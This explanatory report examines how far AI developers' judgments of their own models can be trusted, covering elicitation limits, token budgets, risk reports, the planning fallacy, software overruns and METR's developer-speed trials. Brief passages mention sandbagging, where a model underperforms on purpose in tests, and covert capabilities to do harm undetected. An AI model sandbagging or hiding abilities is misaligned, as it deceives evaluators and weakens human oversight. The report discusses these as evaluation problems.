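# How reliable are AI developers' judgments about their own systems' limits?

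## What developers judge about their systems and why they might get it wrong

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These developers also make most of the public judgments about what their models can do and whether they are safe. Governments, investors and customers rely on these judgments because few outsiders can see enough to form their own. When the research group Epoch AI reran a hard science test on one leading model from each of eight developers, none of its results differed significantly from the scores the companies had published or endorsed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

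### Five kinds of judgment

Developers judge what a model can do now, what it cannot do, what the next model will do and when, whether a model is safe enough to use, and how much AI speeds up their own research. A developer may be good at some of these judgments and poor at others, because a test score and a safety conclusion are different kinds of claim.

| Judgment | What would show it wrong | How soon |
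|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | Outsiders repeat the test and get a clearly lower score | Days or weeks after release |
| The model cannot do this | Anyone gets the model to do it once | Any time from days to years, or never if nobody tries hard enough |
| The next model will do this by a given date | The date passes without it, or the ability arrives early | At the date, often months or a few years away |
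| The model is safe enough to use | Serious harm, a near miss, or the discovery of a hole in the safeguards | Unpredictable |
| AI speeds up our research by this much | A controlled trial, or a measured rate of progress that does not fit | Months for a trial, a year or more for a trend |

How soon a judgment is tested matters as much as the test itself. A developer that inflates a score risks exposure within days. Safety judgments aren't corrected that quickly, because a year without harm may mean that the model is safe or that the developer was lucky. Sometimes a developer corrects its own judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. Six months later it retroactively changed that rating to low, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), after learning that its filters against help with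 biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Staff who read the suspicious conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the February rating had still understated the risk.

Forecasts are difficult for a different reason, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers choose a weaker "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one, test each new model for it, and stop if they find it. This works only if the precursor does come first, and if the dangerous ability takes enough further training that developers can notice the precursor in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called predicting an untrained model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

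Claims about speed tend to mix up two quantities. Uplift is how much faster or more valuable a person's work becomes with AI. Research acceleration is how much faster AI systems improve because AI helps to build them. Uplift can be large while research acceleration stays modest. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research team's time and that AI makes it four times as fast. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.6 times, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. So Anthropic did not contradict itself when it reported in August 2026 that its model Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its production systems and that the company's own research was, in The Next Web's summary, significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

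### Where developers publish these judgments

Developers publish a system card with a model to report their tests of its abilities and safety. They also publish periodic risk reports, which present their arguments about how much danger their models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without detection) and that Anthropic has considered the threats that matter. In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges ways the argument could fail, including that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

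Many of these judgments are about whether a system has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger protections or a fuller safety argument. SiliconANGLE quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but said it was less confident of that than before.

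*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three methods for deciding that a model falls short of a threshold. The least demanding is to compare the model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer may look no further. A more demanding method starts from a bottleneck, a skill that an attacker needs and usually lacks, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, and checks whether the model can supply it. The most realistic method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the results. When a developer uses any of these methods to argue that a model needs no special safeguards, the argument depends on a claim about what the model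 cannot do.

### Why "it cannot" is harder to establish than "it can"

A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, unless the answer was in its training data or it found a way to cheat. A failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool, stopped the run early or given up after too few tries.

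A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail twenty independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Twenty straight failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate that would matter a great deal to an attacker who can make a hundred attempts. More attempts of the same kind only make the estimate more precise for that one prompt, set of tools and time limit.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best possible performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques that include prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. None of these retrains the model, yet according to AISI the gains can match those from five to twenty times as much training compute.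 *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, describes a statement about ability that omits the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A model can do much more when it is allowed to use more tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports experiments that gave models increasingly large token budgets. One exercise, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On narrower hacking tasks, AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated, in good faith, what the models could do.

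AISI concludes that a score is just a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test ends. On a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. A failure after that point gives developers much better evidence of a real limit, at least as far as compute goes.

Tests can also mislead for reasons other than compute. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, and that a model's failure on a substitute is reassuring only if any model that could do the real task would also pass the substitute. A model might do the real task in a way the testers never thought of. It might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said of its sabotage tests that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

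Weak elicitation leads a developer to understate a system's abilities, and therefore its danger. Testers can also overstate them by putting in more effort than a realistic attacker could. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to what such an attacker could manage, since a flaw in the system that only the developer's own engineers could work around may be a real barrier for everyone else. It also notes that developers may choose to err towards more testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

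### Bias, noise and calibration

Judgments can be wrong because of bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average, or noise, which is variation between judgments that ought to agree. When Epoch AI compared evaluators' code, it found that they put even simple multiple-choice questions to models with different wording and settings. Differences like these can shift a score without favouring anyone. Averaging many judgments reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, so a survey of a developer's entire staff can give a precise but wrong answer.

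Forecasts that state probabilities can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a developer's staff make ten forecasts at 80% each and six come true. Good calibration would have meant about eight, so on this record the staff were overconfident by 20 percentage points. But ten forecasts are not many, and someone whose forecasts really do come true 80% of the time will get six or fewer right out of ten about 12% of the time. If the staff had made a hundred independent forecasts and sixty had come true, the chance of a result that low from bad luck alone would be less than one in ten thousand. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators' forecasts of AI capabilities had no track record.

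### What insiders know

The case for trusting developers is that they have more information. They use models that the public has not seen. They know what is in the training data, so they can judge whether a test score might reflect memorised answers. They also know which experiments failed. Companies rarely publish this information, and it is often the best guide to what will be difficult next.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the capabilities it measured were not misleading. An outside evaluator could not have got that assurance from tests alone.

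Unreleased models made a larger difference in 2026, when METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He argued that public models alone could still support the claim that the pace had hardly changed, but that including internal models ruled it out. He also noted that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside forecaster, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR's estimate is right, these outsiders underestimated the acceleration.

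If information matters most, insiders should beat outsiders chiefly on short-range questions, because seeing an unreleased model already gives them much of the answer. Outsiders who gain access should also move towards the insiders' view, as METR did. But access does not settle every question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

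### Why insiders may still misjudge

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. After a year of work, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was about two years, like everyone else's. The book took eight years. The team's estimates varied little but were all far too low, so their close agreement was no sign of accuracy.

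The team predicted from the details of its own case, a method Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. Taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases, known as the reference class, turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because people treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman warns that the near-perfect match between Fox's figures and the eight years the project took was a fluke, and that the outside view normally gives only a rough range.

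If the inside view is to blame, developers should announce dates that are too early for their own products and milestones even when they have nothing to gain by it, and their dates should be least accurate for work unlike anything they have done before. A forecaster who has only a list of past delays should predict the dates more accurately. It is less clear what the inside view implies for forecasts of AI progress as a whole, because a company can ship late while the field moves faster than most people expected, and because there is no agreed reference class for a technology that helps to build its successor.

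Motivated reasoning differs in that it follows a person's interests. In experiments on legal disputes, students randomly assigned to one side of a case overestimated the strength of that side. Practising lawyers also predict results that favour their clients, but they may have chosen those clients because they were already optimistic about the case. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the students. If developers reason in the same way, they would make sincere errors in whichever direction suits them. Product staff and safety staff would read the same results differently, and what they say in private would match what they say in public.

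Staff at AI companies are in much the same situation as the lawyers. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company, while people who think the work is too dangerous have more reason to stay away or leave. If this selection explains staff optimism, employees should have held much the same views before they were hired, and new information should change those views only slowly. Agreement across rival companies would also be weak evidence, because they all recruit from the same group of people who already expect rapid progress.

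Competition can favor optimistic forecasts. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) argue that when builders can renegotiate later, the bidder who most underestimates the true cost typically wins. Investors choosing between AI companies may similarly reward the boldest schedule. The forecasts that reach the public would then be too optimistic even if the average forecast inside the companies were not.

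### Incentives that pull both ways

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggest distinguishing honest error from deliberate misstatement by asking how good the feedback is and how well the forecaster's interests match those of the people relying on the forecast. Weather forecasters learn quickly when they are wrong and have no reason to lie, so their forecasts show little bias. Computer game companies also get plenty of feedback, but to discourage customers from buying a competitor's game, they keep announcing release dates that they miss. Rail planners do worse on both feedback and incentives. Rail projects typically compete for limited government grants, while road projects mostly draw on block funding, and rail cost overruns are about twice as large. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were reported as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the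 road projects. Road projects are also more common, so their planners have more chances to learn, and incentives may not account for the whole gap.

By this reasoning, a developer's benchmark scores should be its most reliable claims, since outsiders can check them at once, and its safety judgments should be among the least reliable. The direction of the error is harder to guess than it is for railways. A developer gains from claiming high ability when it is selling a model or raising money, but it has reason to claim less when measuring the model against a safety threshold, because crossing one brings extra costs and perhaps delay. It also has a legal reason to claim less, since calling a model dangerous and then releasing it creates evidence against the company. Developers also write the thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed one for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an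 attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web noted Anthropic's position that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition.

Some evidence counts against a purely cynical reading of developers' judgments. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that its models might act against their makers' intentions, while saying that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports, credits it in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming facts that it had no obligation to disclose.

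If incentives drive the errors, a developer should make larger claims to customers than to regulators about the same model, and its public statements should sound more confident than its private ones. One case from 2026 fits the second prediction. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, judged that figure more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning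 threshold. If so, the public statement claimed too little. A company with nothing at stake might also have described 1.97 as "not yet" a factor of two, so the case is suggestive at most.

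## The planning fallacy in laboratory studies and software projects

A company has a motive to slant what it tells investors or regulators, but people also misjudge their own schedules when nothing depends on the answer. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own deadlines. Engineers had likewise underestimated repair times for power stations. The error often occurred even when people were penalized for it, so wishful thinking could not fully explain it.

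They blamed the inside view and described how it misleads planners. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but many are possible. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay, its chance of avoiding them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A planner who correctly dismisses each hazard as unlikely will still be late about 40% of the time. Safety margins are rarely large enough, because people adjust their first estimate too little.

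Kahneman and Tversky also thought that detailed knowledge of a project, or intense involvement in it, makes the project seem unique and makes other cases seem less relevant. If so, the detailed knowledge that is the main reason to trust AI developers may also lead them to overlook relevant cases. But the 1977 report offered argument and very little data, and researchers who looked for studies of the planning fallacy in the early 1990s found few.

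### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of their honours thesis. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would finish, and then to give two more dates, one for the best case and one for the worst. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

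| Date the students gave | Average forecast | Students who finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 |
| If everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 |

The theses took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result. Adding three weeks to every forecast would have removed the average error without changing the ranking.

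In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students about tasks they meant to finish in the coming week, and told some of them that the researchers would check their predictions against the results. The warning made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just giving optimistic forecasts to look diligent. Their stated confidence also suggests they were sincere. They felt 74% certain of finishing their schoolwork by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Schoolwork took an average of 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8, and chores such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days against 5.0, so the students underestimated familiar work too.

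In a third study, students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would complete an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work and 3% were about what might go wrong. Another 7% were about past experience, mostly memories of finishing on time. When asked, most students could remember finishing later than they had predicted, but they blamed their own lateness on temporary, one-off causes more often than they did a friend's.

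People neglect the past when they plan, but it is less certain that this neglect causes the error. Students who mentioned past experience were not significantly more likely to finish on time, though this was a weak test because very few students mentioned it.

The last study in the series matters most for outsiders who judge a developer's plans. In it, 123 students acted as observers, each predicting when another student would finish a short computer exercise. They knew that student's own forecast and deadline. Some also read the student's plans, some read the student's account of past punctuality, and some read both. The students doing the exercise had forecast 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers forecast 8.5. The observers overestimated by slightly more than the students had underestimated, and their forecasts were no more accurate. Past experience was mentioned by 48% of the observers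 and 2% of the students doing the exercise. But observers who had read only the plans still forecast 8.0 days, so most of the observers' caution did not come from reading about the student's past punctuality.

### How far software projects overrun

The participants in all these studies were undergraduates, but software projects provide many forecasts by working professionals. Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* and concluded that 60–80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort and cost is probably 30–40%. Jørgensen put the average at about 30% in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) and saw little sign of improvement since the 1980s. None of the surveys used a random sample, response rates were about 50% or lower, and managers who report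 on their own projects may understate the overruns.

For years people quoted a much higher figure, the average cost overrun of 189% that the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in 1994. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that the group's own publications disagreed about what the figure meant. In one place it was the overrun, and in another it was the total cost as a percentage of the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. The average covered only projects classed as troubled, and perhaps cancelled ones. The group had asked executives to "share failure stories", and it seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected its projects, the group replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.

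The Standish figure then fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. According to InfoQ, the group's founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned enough by the first results to leave the 1996 survey unpublished while his staff investigated, and he pointed to real changes in how companies developed software. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspect that the later samples contained fewer failure stories. They describe a report that excused a project costing about two and a half times its estimate because it had done better than the industry average of 189%, a figure that exaggerated how badly projects usually did.

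Even an accurate average hides how unevenly overruns are spread across projects. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average cost of $130 million. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, which used another sample, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one project in six was a disaster, and that these projects went over budget by 200% on average.

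*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has the largest of these datasets, comparing actual with estimated costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) later reported that 1,870 of the projects (40%) overran and 495 (11%) more than doubled in cost. The original paper's figure of 26.5% for projects in the extreme tail is a share of only the projects that overran.

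That 40% is well below the 60–80% in the older surveys. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. Only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached shared their records, and companies that track their costs carefully may also control them better. Roughly half of the projects came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests.

The extreme overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that at least double in cost, the share that exceeds x times the estimate is roughly (x/2)^−1.3. About 12% of them should therefore reach ten times the estimate, and in the data the actual share is higher. The worst case was a small customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. That job alone adds about 0.06 to the sample's mean ratio of actual to estimated cost.

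With a tail this heavy, the average overrun stabilises very slowly as more projects are counted, and it may never stabilise. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises research that puts the equivalent exponent at 0.92 instead of 1.3. The theoretical mean is infinite when the exponent is below 1, so a larger sample would tend to show a larger average overrun.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail to connections between the parts of a system. They simulated projects with 300 components, made one component overrun at random, and passed the overrun on to everything that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a similar tail. The researchers chose to link one component to 75 others and another to 25, in line with earlier findings about real systems, so the simulation is better evidence that connections could produce such a tail than that they caused the real disasters.

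### When the goal may be out of reach

Most software teams know that somebody could build what they have promised. A research team may be attempting something impossible, at least with its chosen method. The planning fallacy literature has very little data on such projects. Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for their remark about scientists. The honours theses were modest research projects, but a student could finish one even if the result was disappointing.

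The software records also tend to lack data on projects that were never finished. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded terminated projects because organisations tend not to keep final figures for them, and none of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed examined whether a team's way of estimating affected its risk of failure. Suppose that seven of ten research projects finish a year late and the other three never finish. The average delay among finished projects is one year, which would badly mislead a new team about its main risk, that of never finishing. In Kahneman's story of the Israeli textbook, two-fifths of the comparable teams had never finished, which was arguably a more useful warning than the seven to ten years that the others took.

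Some research questions have no useful reference class. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, and accepted that experts would have to rely on the details of the case. A team can also reach a different goal from the one it set. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* notes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the project that was first costed, because somebody has revised the design. Research teams can also lower their goal and call an easier result the milestone.

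### Error, strategy or selection

Projects can overrun by 30% on average even when planners reason well, because planners often state the most likely cost, as they typically did in the database that Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled. Costs can rise much further than they can fall, so the average cost is higher than the most likely one. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, the average is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely cost, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost. The share of projects that exceed the most likely cost is Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.44, planners who correctly name the most likely cost every time will see an average overrun of 34%, and 67% of their projects will overrun. Both figures fall within the ranges from the surveys.

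It would help to know what each survey respondent meant by "estimate". In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) argue that the software industry uses such terms so loosely that results on accuracy are not easy to interpret.

More than half of the thesis students missed even the date they had predicted on the assumption that everything would go as poorly as it could, so their forecasts were biased. They weren't bidding against anyone for a contract, which makes this good evidence that honest error exists. Whether honest error explains much of what happens in companies is disputed, because companies' forecasts can also be too low for two other reasons.

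One reason for low estimates is that a manager may submit a low figure on purpose to get a project approved, as happened with some rail forecasts. In surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 8% of organisations in the Netherlands and 16% in New Zealand said they used "price-to-win", setting the estimate at whatever will secure the job. The reviewers suspect that the practice is more common, since most managers would not call it an estimation method even if it affected their figures.

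The other is selection, which requires neither bias nor deceit. If five companies bid their honest estimates for a job, and those estimates scatter around the true cost with a standard deviation of 20%, the lowest bid will on average be about 23% below the true cost. The winner will then overspend by roughly 30%, even though the five bids were right on average. This is called the winner's curse.

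According to Jørgensen, research shows a marked tendency to underestimate when suppliers compete on price. In less competitive settings, such as software that a company develops for its own use, there is no such tendency and sometimes the reverse. If a universal cognitive bias caused most overruns, in-house teams would tend to underestimate too. Competition therefore probably causes more overruns among professionals than honest error does.

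However, the comparison cannot separate selection from strategy, because optimistic bidders are more likely to be chosen and bidders also have a reason to bid below their real estimates. Bidders also tend to know what the client hopes to pay, and Jørgensen reports that this knowledge pulls estimates towards the client's figure without the estimator noticing. It would be evidence of selection if the losing bids were accurate on average and only the winning bids were low, and evidence of strategy if bidders' private estimates were higher than the bids they submitted.

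In the 2022 data, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times. Agencies understating costs to win approval might explain the difference. But the public projects were also about twice as large to begin with, and the median ratios (1.0 and 0.9) were close.

Motives can also bias sincere beliefs. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model fits earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly increased it. An AI company that rewards speed may therefore get schedules that are too short from staff who sincerely believe them.

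### What reduces the error

Buehler and colleagues tested whether thinking about the past helps people predict when they will finish a task. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish the exercise if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen.

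Recall alone helped little, and the second group's forecasts were still a day too early on average. Students in the third group forecast 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of the control group. But a typical forecast in every group was still about two days too early or too late. The third group's average was right because forecasts that were too late balanced those that were too early. This kind of correction improves the average of many forecasts but leaves individual forecasts about as unreliable as before.

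The students' past experience would also have been a poor guide if they had followed it strictly. They remembered finishing assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one three to five days before. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and says of the reply, "This answer is true. Deal with it." For these students, an answer based on the assignments they remembered would have been too pessimistic.

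Reference-class forecasting is a formal version of the same idea. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps: choose a class of similar cases, find out how they turned out, make an intuitive estimate, judge how predictable such cases are, and move the estimate towards the class average accordingly. They admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Choosing the class takes judgment, because a broader class gives better statistics but less close comparisons. *From Nobel Prize to project management* records that the American Planning Association encouraged planners in 2005 to use the method alongside their traditional ones, but this endorsement doesn't show that the method works.

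The support from software projects is more direct but less controlled. Jørgensen concludes that estimates become more accurate when companies use relevant data from similar past projects. He also recommends averaging estimates from people with different backgrounds who have not seen each other's figures. He advises companies to base the range around an estimate on the size of their past errors, because the ranges that experts give from judgment are consistently too narrow.

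The evidence on whether breaking a task into parts improves predictions is mixed. Kahneman and Tversky warned that estimating a cost by adding up its components draws attention to the details of the case and away from similar cases. But some experiments suggest that people predict more realistically when they divide "homework" into separate assignments, and Jørgensen finds that checklists help because estimators forget fewer activities.

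Teams can also build and deliver a system in stages, revising it as they go. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) suggests that such flexible methods may reduce overruns. In one comparison of 42 projects, teams using them exceeded their planned effort by 9% on average, compared with 29% for teams that worked through a fixed sequence. The comparison relied on interviews with managers, and the projects that suited flexible methods may have been easier.

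### Which judgments about AI this evidence covers

AI developers build software in teams, so the evidence applies most directly to their dates and budgets. They are likely to claim too much by promising to finish too soon or too cheaply, and some have missed the dates they announced for products. Most frontier models are in-house projects, so Jørgensen's comparison suggests that a developer's internal schedule should be less biased than the one it shows to investors who could put their money elsewhere. Outsiders who doubt every date a developer gives may overcorrect, and predict dates that are too late by as much as the students' observers did.

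None of these studies measured how well people judge the upper limit of what a system can do. A student who expected to finish a thesis in 34 days and took 55 was wrong about the time but may have been right about its quality. Similarly, a developer can release a model three months late and find it more capable than anyone on the team predicted.

There is also no reason to expect schedule estimates and capability judgments to err in the same direction. Nearly every disruption makes a project take longer than planned, but developers can overestimate a system's ability if the test answers were in its training data, or underestimate it if the testers gave up early. It would therefore make no sense to cut a capability claim by 30% because software projects overrun by 30%.

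A forecast that some model will match human researchers by 2028 combines a schedule estimate with a belief that the developer's approach can get that far at all. The planning fallacy suggests that the date is too early, but records of finished software projects are almost no help in judging whether the approach can succeed.

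## Trials and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up its users

People who believe that AI made their work faster may never find out whether they are right, because nobody observes how long the same work would have taken without it. AI developers still rely on such beliefs. In 2026, Anthropic used its employees' impressions of one model as its main evidence that the model fell short of a capability threshold. A year earlier, METR had tested whether people can judge AI's effect on their speed, in an experiment that measured how long comparable work takes with and without AI.

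### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The 246 completed tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

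On tasks that allowed AI, programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can rise without anyone getting more done. In this trial, programmers wrote down their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not look more productive merely because AI lengthened their code or split one job into several.

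| Whose judgment | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' belief was wrong by 22 percentage points.

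The outside experts predicted less accurately than the programmers, even though METR had described the study to them in detail and offered them money for accurate predictions. The machine learning experts made a large error as a group, although some of them worked at frontier AI companies and had inside knowledge of the models. All four judgments in the table overstated what AI could do.

The programmers could judge fairly well how long a task took, but they were wrong about how long it would have taken without AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. The measured times were the programmers' own records of how long they spent on each task, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

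The slowdown is odd because AI was optional. Programmers could have worked without it on any task where they knew it would waste time. So they must either have misjudged when AI would help or have wanted something other than speed. Becker and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation and listed over-optimism among five likely causes. Their evidence for the second was mixed, though some programmers said that working with AI took less effort. People may well remember a task as shorter if they found it less tiring.

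Screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for its output and checking the result. Their screens were also idle for longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. The other likely causes of the slowdown were that the projects were large, that the programmers already knew them very well, and that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

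These causes limit how far the slowdown applies. In an earlier experiment, programmers who built a simple web server from scratch finished 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that their result did not show AI to be useless in other settings, and that better models might soon speed up work even on mature projects. The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown it measured does not show whether AI helps today.

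The finding about self-report has dated less because it concerns people more than models. Programmers used AI for dozens of hours on work they knew well and did not notice that it was slowing them down. The evidence is still narrow. In 2026 METR knew of no other study that had measured perceived and real gains for the same people in the same units. The trial also doesn't show that people always overestimate AI's help by about 40 percentage points, since it covers one group and one generation of tools. Where AI saves a great deal of time, the error could be smaller, or people could underestimate the help.

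### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that these ten now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

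METR called the data unreliable anyway, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

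Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 80% on the rest, or 45% overall. If the programmer submits only the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. As AI becomes more useful, people hold back more tasks and the estimate falls further below the real saving. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the real speed-up.

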